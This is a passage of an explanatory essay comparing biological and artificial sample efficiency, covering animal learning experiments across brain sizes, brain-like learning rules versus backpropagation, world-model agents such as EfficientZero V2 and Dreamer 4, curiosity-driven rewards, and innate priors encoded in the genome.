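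The count of 10,000 probably overstates how long mice take to understand such a task. Neuroscience News' *Brain Activity Reveals How We Learn From Mistakes* reports an experiment in which mice learned a task in 20 to 40 attempts but kept making errors, perhaps to test what they knew. The count of ten rewards understates how much experience a mouse had, because a mouse makes about 2,000 choices an hour in the maze and may have made up to a thousand before its first drink. Even so, the same brain can look very efficient or very inefficient, depending on the task and on what the researchers count.

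A more direct test of size is to compare normal animals with ones missing part of the brain. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), in *Mice in the Manhattan Maze*, used a different maze, with a route of nine correct turns. Normal mice learned it in about ten round trips. Mutant mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex took two to three times as long, but they eventually found the best routes and learned later mazes faster. One still knew a maze after a 34-day break.

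The mutants' difficulty seems to lie in exploring. *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mutants took about three times as long as normal mice to find the reward, but then learned a short route to it in one go, as normal mice do. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) also uses computer models to study normal mice, and concludes that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse builds a picture of the maze.

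If only rewards count as data, these mice needed only slightly more data than normal mice, despite lacking most of their cortex. If exploration counts too, they may have needed two or three times as much. Neither comparison isolates the effect of brain size, because the mutants lack particular structures and the rest of their brains developed without them.

### Learning in one trial with a tiny brain

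Insects can learn some things from a single example, the fewest any animal could learn from. To test honeybees, researchers release a smell and then offer sugar water. A bee that has learned the connection sticks out its tongue at the smell alone. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, Pamir, Szyszka and colleagues (2014) analysed 3,298 bees from 25 datasets. In one dataset of 118 bees, the bees most often started responding on the second trial, after a single pairing of smell and sugar.

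The average response of a group of bees rises gradually, which makes learning look slower than it is. Some bees never learn, but those that learn usually do so quickly and keep responding. Among bees that had learned, memory a day later could be just as good after one pairing as after several.

Fruit flies can learn an association in one session with even fewer neurons. *The Neural Correlations of Olfactory Associative Reward Memories in Drosophila* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2024) describes the usual method. Hungry flies spend two minutes with one smell and no food, then two minutes with another smell and sugar. When they later choose between the smells, flies that have learned go to the one paired with sugar. A single session with electric shocks instead of sugar can leave a memory that lasts up to a day. The part of the fly's brain that stores these associations has only about 2,200 main neurons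 on each side.

Mice have 500 times as many neurons as flies, and they can also learn to fear a harmless signal after one painful experience. No animal can learn in less than one trial, so this kind of learning can't show whether a larger brain needs fewer examples.

Harder tasks could show a larger difference between big and small brains, but they are also difficult to compare fairly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that choosing correctly at six junctions takes about 9.5 bits of information, which the mice learned from about ten rewards. A bee that learns which of two smells means sugar gains at most one bit from one reward. By this crude measure, mice and bees both learn about one bit per reward, although a mouse has at least 75 times as many neurons.

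### Learning a rule

A large brain might be more useful for learning general rules. Wright and Katz (2006) trained rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. They kept doubling the number of training pictures and tested the animals on new ones. The monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones once the training set reached 128 pictures, while the pigeons needed 256. A rhesus monkey has about 6.4 billion neurons, roughly 20 times as many as a pigeon.

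So in this comparison, the animals with much larger brains needed half as many different pictures. But Wright, Magnotti and colleagues (2017) later gave the same task to magpies, which have about 900 million neurons, a seventh as many as the monkeys. The magpies needed 128 pictures, as the monkeys had, and did better than the monkeys when all the animals had trained on only eight, so the monkeys' extra neurons evidently didn't help them here.

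*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes experiments in which honeybees, which have fewer than a million neurons, also learned a version of this rule. But according to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, bees succeed only if the delay between the two things they compare is short, while delay makes no difference to capuchins. A larger brain may therefore let an animal use a rule in more situations, even if the animal doesn't learn the rule from fewer examples.

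| Animal | Neurons | Task | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 150,000 | Link a smell with food or a shock | One session of a few minutes |
| Honeybee | under 1 million | Link a smell with sugar | One pairing, for many bees |
| Mouse | about 75 million | Learn a route with six junctions | About 10 rewards |
| Mouse | about 75 million | Turn a wheel according to a light | About 10,000 trials |
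| Pigeon | about 310 million | Judge new pictures as same or different | 256 training pictures |
| Magpie | about 900 million | Judge new pictures as same or different | 128 training pictures |
| Rhesus monkey | about 6.4 billion | Judge new pictures as same or different | 128 training pictures |

Comparing closely related species removes some of the differences between animals. Collado, Montaner and colleagues (2021) caught 120 wild bees of 16 species for *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*. They offered each bee a blue strip and a yellow strip, one with sugar water and the other with plain water. After seven training trials, the bees chose the right colour about 64% of the time, and species with heavier brains did better.

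Bigger bees usually have heavier brains, but they may also differ from smaller bees in eyesight, strength or appetite. Collado and colleagues also report a benefit from having a large brain for one's body size, but the evidence is weak because the range of plausible values includes zero. They also had to leave out 45 bees that ignored the test, including carpenter bees, which are among the largest bees. *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists* raises the possibility that the test gives bees that visit many kinds of flowers an advantage over specialists.

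Brain size doesn't fully explain what an animal can learn, even among bees. *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* cites a study in which honeybees learned a matching task that a stingless bee couldn't. It argues that a larger brain allows more memory and more parallel processing, but that a particular skill doesn't necessarily require one.

### Are small brains ready-made for these tasks?

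Small brains may learn quickly because evolution has prepared them for certain tasks. A bee has to find flowers, so it would be strange if it took hundreds of trials to connect a smell with sugar. It could have evolved a circuit that is ready to connect almost any smell with food, so that it only has to learn which one. Bees can't be born knowing which smell to expect in the laboratory, since researchers often swap the rewarded smell from bee to bee.

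Bees learn other associations less easily. In *Aversive Training of Honey Bees in an Automated Y-Maze*, bees learned to avoid a coloured light that came with punishment. The memory they formed after one trial was gone a day later, and they needed at least two trials to form a lasting one. They also learned some pairs of colours more easily than others.

Mice seem to be born with habits that help them explore tunnels. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice in the maze avoided turning back and tended to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse that followed a few such habits, with no memory of where it had been, explored about 87% as efficiently as a real one. The habits were almost identical in all 19 mice, whether or not the mice were looking for water, so the researchers suspect the habits are innate.

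Escaping from danger may work similarly. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice learn the shortest route to shelter while exploring, before anything has threatened them. They have to learn the layout, but not that a short escape route is a good one.

Innate preparation probably explains much of the difference between the maze and the steering wheel, but it explains less convincingly how bees learn "same" and "different". That takes them dozens of rewarded visits, which is slow for a bee but fast compared with most artificial networks. Evolution may have helped there too, since a bee has to recognise landmarks and flowers it has seen before. If an animal needs few examples because it is born prepared, we can learn little from it about what its synapse count contributes.

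### Larger and smaller human brains

People differ much less in what they are born ready to learn, so comparing them avoids some of these problems. In a meta-analysis covering more than 26,000 people, Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) found a correlation between brain volume and IQ in the mid-0.20s, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. People whose brains are about 10% larger than average score roughly 4 points higher on average.

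Some of this could come from differences between families, such as nutrition. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings in a sample of 1,022 people. They found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error, so the sibling with the larger brain tends to score slightly higher. Earlier studies with fewer than 100 people had not detected this.

The effect is small, but larger than the scaling law predicts. According to the corrected Chinchilla law, a network with 110 trillion parameters would need only about 0.03% less text than one with 100 trillion, if both learned from a child's worth of words. If brain volume really raises scores, it is probably not because extra synapses reduce the data needed. Volume may instead be correlated with better wiring or better health during development. IQ tests also measure what people can do, and only indirectly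 how many examples they needed to learn it.

A comparison of men and women supports the same conclusion. Men have about 16% more neurons in the neocortex on average, yet the average IQ scores of men and women are nearly equal. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the designers of IQ tests have generally tried to avoid questions that favour either sex.

Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) followed 71 such children. Of the 53 with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested patients years after childhood surgery on recognising faces and words, which normally depend more on opposite hemispheres. The patients averaged above 80% accuracy whichever hemisphere remained, but they were less accurate than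 people with whole brains.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* treats such recoveries as a sign that the brain has far more connections than it needs. That may be right, but many of these children had serious learning difficulties before the operation. The hemisphere they lost was also already working badly, so the other may have taken over some of its work years earlier.

Recovery doesn't count against the scaling law either, because halving a network from 100 trillion parameters to 50 trillion should raise the amount of text it needs by only about a quarter of a percent. Recovery is harder to reconcile with Gwern's view that human-like learning requires a very large network. If the minimum were close to the size of a whole brain, children with one hemisphere shouldn't be able to learn to speak and read, but many do.

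### More synapses in childhood

Synapse numbers also change over a lifetime. Density in the frontal cortex peaks in early childhood, and the brain then removes more synapses than it adds, a process called pruning. In part of the prefrontal cortex, Petanjek and colleagues (2011) found two to three times as many synaptic spines in childhood as in adulthood, and the decline continued through people's twenties.

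The timing of synapse growth fits the idea that having more synapses helps the brain learn from less data. Children have the most synapses at the age when they are learning a first language and have the least knowledge to build on. Artificial networks can also need more connections to find a solution than to store it, so the brain might grow extra synapses for learning and remove them afterwards.

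But it is hard to show that children's surplus of synapses makes them more sample efficient. Adults and teenagers usually progress faster than young children when they start a second language, although people who start young tend to end up speaking it better. Older learners already know one language and much more about the world, which could offset any disadvantage from having fewer synapses.

Pruning could also improve learning because, by Raman and O'Leary's reasoning, removing useless synapses would reduce the total noise. They point out that several developmental disorders combine unusually dense connections in the cortex with learning difficulties. This fits their theory, but people with these disorders differ from others in many ways besides their number of synapses.

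### Why do large-brained animals grow up slowly?

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern puzzles over the long human childhood and notes that other primates, whales, elephants and clever birds tend to have long childhoods too. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. Gwern doubts that a lack of food explains the slow development, because plentiful calories have brought puberty forward but don't seem to have made the brain develop much faster.

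Energy may matter more than Gwern allows. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) estimated that the brain's glucose use peaks at around age five, when it is equivalent to about two-thirds of the energy the body uses at rest. Children's bodies grow slowest at about the time their brains need the most energy. Bodily growth may be delayed while the brain develops, which would fit Gwern's view that the brain's own development is what takes so long.

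That development may be slow because a large brain takes a long time to build, even if it needs few examples to learn. Garwicz and colleagues (2009) compared the ages at which 24 mammal species start to walk, counting from conception instead of birth. Adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variation, and people started walking at about the age expected for their brain size. A foal walks on its first day largely because more of its development happens in the womb.

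The length of childhood also depends on how much there is to learn. A learner that gets twice as much from each example will still take longer to grow up if it has ten times as much to learn. Similarly, companies often train large language models for longer than small ones because the large ones can keep improving.

Slow maturation neither supports nor refutes the claim that large brains learn more per example. Young ravens show how quickly a small brain can mature. Pika and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens tests designed for apes, on subjects such as quantities, causes and communication. By four months old, the ravens did about as well on most of the tests as adult chimpanzees and orangutans, whose brains are more than 20 times as heavy.

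## Does the brain have a better learning algorithm?

The brain may learn better than today's AI models, but nobody has found an algorithm that reduces the data needed by anything close to a thousandfold. Learning rules modelled on the brain beat backpropagation in some small networks but usually do worse in larger ones. World models, which let a learner practise on imagined experience, have done more than these rules to reduce the real experience a machine needs, but they require a lot of computation. Innate drives such as curiosity can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but no one has measured how much they reduce the data a child needs.

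### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output. To find how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributed, it multiplies the error by the strength of that neuron's connection to the output. It then works back to the input, using the results from each layer to do the same for the layer before. Every connection then changes in proportion to its share of the error.

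Several of these steps would be difficult for a brain. The error has to travel backwards through connections of the same strength as the forward ones, but signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) adds that backpropagation needs global coordination and long-range communication. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) points out that backpropagation also needs a separate backward phase, while brain circuits run continuously.

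The brain could still do something similar to backpropagation. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) note that some neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond when events differ from expectations. They built a model of the cortex in which some neurons carry predictions and others carry errors. The model learns without separate phases and closely approximates backpropagation.

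There is also some direct evidence of detailed error signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each. They report teaching signals tailored to particular neurons, which backpropagation also relies on. If the cortex approximates backpropagation, its learning rule probably isn't why people learn from so little data, which leaves more for size or something else to explain.

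The benefit of size may also depend on how detailed the error signals are. *Frozen algorithms* gives the example of a tennis coach who marks each serve out of ten. The player can't tell from the mark whether to hit harder or keep their head up. Similarly, when one signal guides more connections, a smaller share of the changes it causes is useful.

### Does knowing more mean learning better?

In the exchange reproduced in Digital Scholarship, Hinton took chatbots' greater knowledge as a sign that they learn better than the brain. But storing a lot of data in few connections is a different task from learning from little data with many. Even someone who perfectly remembered their 200 million words would have stored only about 0.00001 bits of language per synapse, so the brain would store less per connection than a chatbot however good its learning rule was.

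That calculation leaves out everything people learn through their senses, but text is the source of most of the facts that chatbots know and people don't. Hinton's comparison shows that backpropagation is very good at storing knowledge when data are plentiful, but not whether it learns more from a single example than the brain's learning rule does.

### A rule that wins in small networks

The best evidence for a biological advantage comes from *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024). Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the neurons' activity changes as a result. The paper proposes an alternative called prospective configuration, in which the neurons first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer, and the connections then change to make that activity more likely.

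The paper illustrates this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A tiny network can represent the bear's expectations. One neuron responds to the sight of the river and activates a hidden neuron, which activates one neuron for the sound and another for the smell. All the connections start with a strength of 1, so both expectations are also 1.

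Backpropagation weakens the connection to the sound, but also the connection from the sight of the river to the hidden neuron, which both expectations share. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step lowers the expected sound to 0.64 and the expected smell to 0.80. The bear is now less confident about the smell, which it had predicted correctly.

Prospective configuration holds the sight and the correct outcomes fixed while the hidden neuron's activity settles at the value that fits them best, which is two-thirds. That activity is too low to predict the smell, so the rule strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted sound gets almost the same correction, falling to 0.65, but the predicted smell falls only to 0.93.

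With less of this interference, the network should have less to relearn. Song and colleagues tested the idea mainly on small pictures of clothing, tuning the learning rate separately for each rule. Prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when the network had few training pictures, when it updated its connections after every picture, and when it alternated between two tasks. In one test, a 15-layer network trained on only 60 pictures of each type of clothing reduced its error faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation.

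Prospective configuration may also explain some human behavior. Song and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to bring a reward, and the better option sometimes switched. When a choice brought no reward, brain scans suggested that people then expected less from that option and more from the other. A small network reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation.

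These experiments measured how quickly errors fell, not how much data a better rule saves, so we can't compare their results with the sevenfold limit for size. Most of the networks also had only 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose small networks partly because heavily overparameterised ones get more than 95% of the clothing pictures right with either rule. So a larger network may provide some of the same benefit as a better rule. But those large networks had 60,000 training pictures, and the rules might still differ with only a few hundred.

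A later paper, *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026), suggests that the answer depends on the network. In it, Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz studied predictive coding, a type of network that uses prospective configuration. They derived how much its updates, and those of backpropagation, interfere with what the network already predicts correctly. Backpropagation interferes most in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained, and predictive coding has its largest advantage in those networks.

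So the need for a better rule grows with a network's depth and shrinks with its width. The advantage in trained networks could matter for people, because adults nearly always learn new things with a brain that already knows a great deal. It could also matter for Gwern's proposal, which calls for a deep and narrow network but keeps backpropagation. The mathematics covers only simplified networks whose neurons just add up their inputs, though small experiments with ordinary networks gave similar results.

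### Brain-like rules at scale

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern says that every biologically plausible rule so far has at best done about as well as backpropagation. The small experiments above are exceptions, but he is mostly right about larger networks.

Direct feedback alignment, a well-studied alternative, sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random connections, so the brain wouldn't need matching backward connections or a layer-by-layer calculation. This works because the forward connections gradually adapt to the random feedback. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by giving each layer a small helper network that learns how the later layers turn that layer's activity into an answer. The table shows the percentage of new pictures that each method labelled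 correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten types of picture and CIFAR-100 has a hundred.

| Network and pictures | Backpropagation | Random feedback | With helper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.3 | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 50.5 |

The helper networks close much of the gap with backpropagation. They match it in AlexNet, which has only a few layers, but still do much worse in the far deeper ResNet-32. All the methods were trained on the same pictures, so on these tasks the brain-like rules mostly learned less from the same data.

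Predictive coding has recently come closer to matching backpropagation. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The researchers describe their network as the first predictive coding network to work at this scale.

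But this success is weak evidence about sample efficiency, because the method is so close to backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues nudged the network's output slightly towards or away from the right answer, and the smaller the nudge, the closer the updates come to those of backpropagation. Song and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from letting the neurons' activity change a lot before learning, which small nudges prevent.

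Brain-like rules have a much shorter record with language. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes networks of more than 100 layers that do well on simple tasks, but treats language models trained on trillions of tokens as a distant goal. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model that could still produce language when trained without tracing errors back through earlier words, but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. The researchers hadn't designed it to train that way, so a model built for the purpose might do better.

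### Practising in the imagination

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the learner's own actions. A learner with one can try out actions in its predictions without using up real experience.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can help in the Atari test, which allows two hours of play at each of 26 games. The agent uses its world model to compare the likely results of several moves before choosing one. It also re-evaluates recordings of its earlier play with its latest model, so it can learn from the same game more than once.

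On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. A few high scores, such as almost 14 in Breakout, raise the mean a lot. The human tester did better on 11 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, a detective game with few rewards, the agent got 100 points and the human got nearly 70,000. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the agent scored no points.

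Better world models account for some of the progress on this test. MuZero, an older agent that also plans with a learned model, had a mean score of 0.56. EfficientZero, the predecessor of V2, had a mean score of 1.95 after the same amount of play. One of EfficientZero's main changes was to train the world model more directly to predict what happens next in the game.

A world model can partly make up for a smaller network. EfficientZero V2 has fewer parameters than the enlarged agent that Schwarzer and colleagues built, which had a mean human-normalized score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. But size also helps agents that have world models, since larger versions of Dreamer needed less play to learn.

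Dreamer 4 goes further by learning Minecraft without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. It learned to predict the game, then to imitate the players. Finally, it practised in a simulation made of its own predictions, where it could improve on the play it had copied.

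The test was to find a diamond within an hour, starting with nothing in a new world. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7% of 1,000 attempts. It was the first agent to find a diamond after learning from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29% of attempts. Practising in imagination helped more with harder steps than with easier ones.

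Hafner and colleagues emphasise that Dreamer 4 did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. Much of that reduction came from better data and more modern training rather than from imagination. OpenAI's agent learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with software guessing which keys the players had pressed. A simple agent that only imitated people also beat OpenAI's agent, using part of the 2,541 hours of recordings with the real key presses.

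Including the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings gave the world model most of the benefit of having them all. This may be the most useful result for comparison with people. Someone who has watched a lot of driving from the passenger seat may similarly need only a little practice to connect what they have seen with the pedals and the wheel.

An earlier version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds by playing Minecraft, with no human examples. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every trained copy found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. People surely need far less practice, though they already know things that help, such as what a pickaxe is for.

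World models haven't made driving software as data-efficient as people either. Waymo and Tesla both train their software in simulations made by learned world models, but they have still used far more driving experience than a teenager gets.

The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train on text that it has written itself. On 200 million tokens, this did about as well as a single infinitely large network would, cutting the data needed by a little over half. In a larger and more elaborate version, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn one document into another on a related subject, then added its output to the training text. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have produced.

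### Should imagined games count?

Steven Byrnes objects to leaving imagined experience out of the comparison. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself, in one case 40 million times. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still think the 40 million games important for understanding how it learns.

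He adds that imagined practice replaces real data instead of adding to it, because someone playing chess in their head is barely paying attention to what they see and hear. On this view, repeated text and imagined play are useful to engineers who are short of data, but do little to explain why people learn so efficiently.

One reply is that most human practice might be unconscious and much faster than real life, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible. The brain does replay memories during sleep, but people sleep for about half as long as they are awake, so replay would have to run about 2,000 times faster than real life to provide a thousand times as much experience. Recordings from rats suggest it runs perhaps 5 to 20 times faster.

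Whether to count imagined games depends on what we want to know. They use computation but no real data, so a robotics company could reasonably ignore them when it works out how many hours of practice its robots need. But if a machine matches a person only after imagining a thousand times as much, the person still learns more from each experience, real or imagined. World models could then help AI catch up, but they wouldn't explain how people learn from so little data.

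### Drives and curiosity

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that evolution's main contribution may have been good reward functions, which determine what feels pleasant or unpleasant. Hunger and pain are simple examples. Others might make a baby enjoy faces, or make a child want approval and get bored with what it already understands. A brain with a general learning algorithm and these rewards could learn a lot in a short life because it would spend its time on things that matter.

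Curiosity could reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a reward lies at the end of a route with 20 junctions, each with four exits, and a wrong turn leads back to the start. A learner that chooses at random and is rewarded only at the end would need about a trillion attempts to find the route. If each new place is also rewarding, the learner can remember how it got there and continue from that point. It then has to try at most four exits at each junction, or 80 in total.

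Agent57, a game-playing program from DeepMind, used rewards for novelty and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari test. These rewards made it possible to learn hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where agents that explore at random hardly ever score points. But Agent57 trained on billions of frames, compared with 400,000 in the two-hour test, so it was still far less sample efficient than a person.

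Good rewards could help a brain of any size learn from less data, so this explanation could work alongside size. But it fits some kinds of learning better than others. Good rewards could explain why a child practises talking, but a language model already gets feedback on every token it reads. To explain why the child needs less data, rewards would also have to help the child learn more from each word, perhaps by directing attention to the useful ones. Byrnes has written a lot about the brain's reward functions and thinks they matter for making AI safe, but he attributes most of the difference in learning to an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

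### Do children choose informative data?

A learner that chooses its own examples can, in theory, need far fewer of them. Suppose someone wants to find the lowest of 1,000 volume settings at which a sound is audible. They need about ten tests if they always test the middle of the remaining range, but they would need hundreds just to get close if they chose settings at random. Language models mostly learn from whatever text engineers give them, while a child can ask questions and pick up objects.

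Gwern accepts that choosing what to learn from could in principle explain the whole gap, but he doubts that children choose well enough. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore games and computers mostly at random, when an adult would learn faster by being more systematic. These are everyday observations, not experiments, and children may still learn something from a video on the tenth viewing, just as language models gain from repeated text. Even so, there is little sign that children make the near-perfect choices that a thousandfold saving in data would require.

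The order in which children meet things probably isn't the explanation either. Several BabyLM entrants arranged their training text from easy to hard, and it helped very little. The feedback people get on their own mistakes is a more promising explanation. A child who says "goed" may hear "went" in reply, while ordinary training gives a model only text that others wrote. AI companies now do more training on models' own attempts, but it still usually takes many attempts at each problem.

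### Is the brain a huge language model?

Byrnes concedes that one can tell a coherent story in which the brain is like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, and that this would explain both its sample efficiency and why AI hasn't caught up. He rejects the story for several reasons:

- People keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends.
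- He thinks the brain learns by reinforcement with a world model, which is not how companies train language models.
- The brain has no "true" imitative learning. Training directly adjusts a language model to produce the words that a person wrote. A child who hears a word still has to work out how to move its mouth to say it, and has to want to.
- The small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

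These are good reasons to doubt that the brain would follow the Chinchilla law, which describes transformers learning to predict text. They are weaker evidence that the brain has a better algorithm, because a difference in design doesn't necessarily save data. For example, having to work out how to say a word probably makes a child's task harder. Larger networks also learn more per example in image recognition and in world models, so the benefit of size isn't limited to language models. Byrnes says he has further reasons from neuroscience that he prefers not to discuss.

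Byrnes was commenting on an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author replied that there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, which uses a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, less than a quarter of the time a sixteen-year-old has been awake.

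## How much do people know before the counted learning begins?

People start most tasks already knowing a lot. When researchers hid most of the familiar clues in one video game, players took about 11 times as long to finish. Some of this knowledge comes from evolution and some from earlier experience. It is a better explanation of how people learn a particular task quickly than of how they learn language from so few words over a whole childhood. Language models also gain prior knowledge from training, and the best ones can now learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer actions than a typical person.

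### Six berries or two hundred

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data. Suppose a newcomer and an experienced forager find a new kind of bush, and each wants to be 99.5% sure that the next berry will be sweet. Every berry they taste is sweet. Both use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs with new evidence.

The newcomer assumes that any share of sweet berries, from none to all, is equally likely. After n sweet berries in a row, Bayes' rule gives the next one a chance of being sweet of

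(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This reaches 99.5% after 198 berries.

The forager has found that nine kinds of bush in ten have berries that all taste the same, and that these are as often sweet as bitter. For the remaining tenth, the forager assumes what the newcomer does. After six sweet berries, the calculation is:

- A bush with only one taste had a 1/2 chance of producing six sweet berries. Multiplying by the prior of 0.9 gives 0.45.
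- A mixed bush had a 1/7 chance. Multiplying by 0.1 gives about 0.014.
- The chance that the bush is mixed is therefore 0.014 out of 0.464, or about 3%. One time in eight, a mixed bush would then produce a bitter berry, so the overall chance of a bitter one is about 0.4%.

The forager needs six berries and the newcomer needs 198, although they use the same formula. Someone who counted only the berries from this bush might think the forager has a larger brain or a better learning algorithm. The gap grows with the certainty required. To be 99.95% sure, the newcomer needs 1,998 berries and the forager needs 20.

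The line between a prior and an algorithm isn't sharp. Weight decay, for example, amounts to a prior that most parameters are close to zero.

The forager's earlier experience with berries was also data. Earlier experience can explain why a teenager needs only 30 hours of driving practice, but it is harder for it to explain why a person needs only 200 million words, because that total includes all the words heard earlier. Prior knowledge can explain the total only if it comes from evolution or from experience other than language, such as what a child sees and touches.

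The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering gives the example of a child who hears the word "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal. The child already divides the world into objects and animals, so they have little left to learn except the name. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra".

### What evolution could have supplied

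The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of deer mice, whose burrows differ between species. Young raised by a mother of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

He argues that evolution tends to favour inborn ability. If one species is almost fully competent at birth and a similar one needs a month to learn, more of the first will survive to breed. Learning helps when the surroundings change too quickly for evolution to keep up. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn which ones have fruit.

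Innate structure can also make learning faster. Monkeys prefer faces the first time they see any, though they still have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas may give children a similar start with grammar and vocabulary.

Part of his argument is out of date, because he assumed that larger networks need more labelled examples. The evidence from animals doesn't depend on that assumption.

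The genome is far too small to list the connections of a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters. The total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador calculates how much space a full list of the brain's connections would take. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits. Doing that for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The true figure is probably lower, since neurons connect mostly to others nearby. But even one bit per synapse would come to 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

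Patel uses the same mismatch in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to answer people who call evolution our pre-training. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes and he puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, so he concludes that we can't have inherited anything equivalent from evolution. He apparently counts each base pair as a byte, but the correct figure is smaller, which strengthens his point.

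He is right that the genome can't contain a trained brain, but a much smaller prior could still greatly reduce the data the brain needs. The forager needed to know little more than that nine in ten kinds of bush have only one taste.

The genome could also have room for much of what a child would otherwise have to learn from speech, since a person's 200 million words hold only about 130 megabytes of information, less than a fifth of the genome's capacity. Time is a tighter limit than capacity. Cars, spreadsheets and any particular language are too recent for knowledge of them to have evolved. A baby adopted abroad learns whatever language the new family speaks.

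### Growing a network from a small genome

A genome can save space by storing rules for building a brain instead of a list of connections. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could specify every synapse. A larger brain needs a rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours". That rule is equally short for a thousand neurons or a billion, so a larger brain needn't require a larger genome.

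Zador, in *Critique of Pure Learning*, a set of slides, describes an artificial version that he developed with Alex Koulakov. A small "genome" network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The training goes in a cycle:

1. Train the full network on a task.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the full network's connections.
3. Use the genome network to grow a new full network.
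4. Train the new network and repeat.

The newly grown networks could already do much of the task before any training of their own. For handwritten digits and small photographs, the genome could be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the network it produced. In one test on Beam Rider, an Atari shooting game, a genome of 9,994 parameters produced a network with 3.3 million. Performance in the first five games was still good when the genome was 3,600 times smaller than the network.

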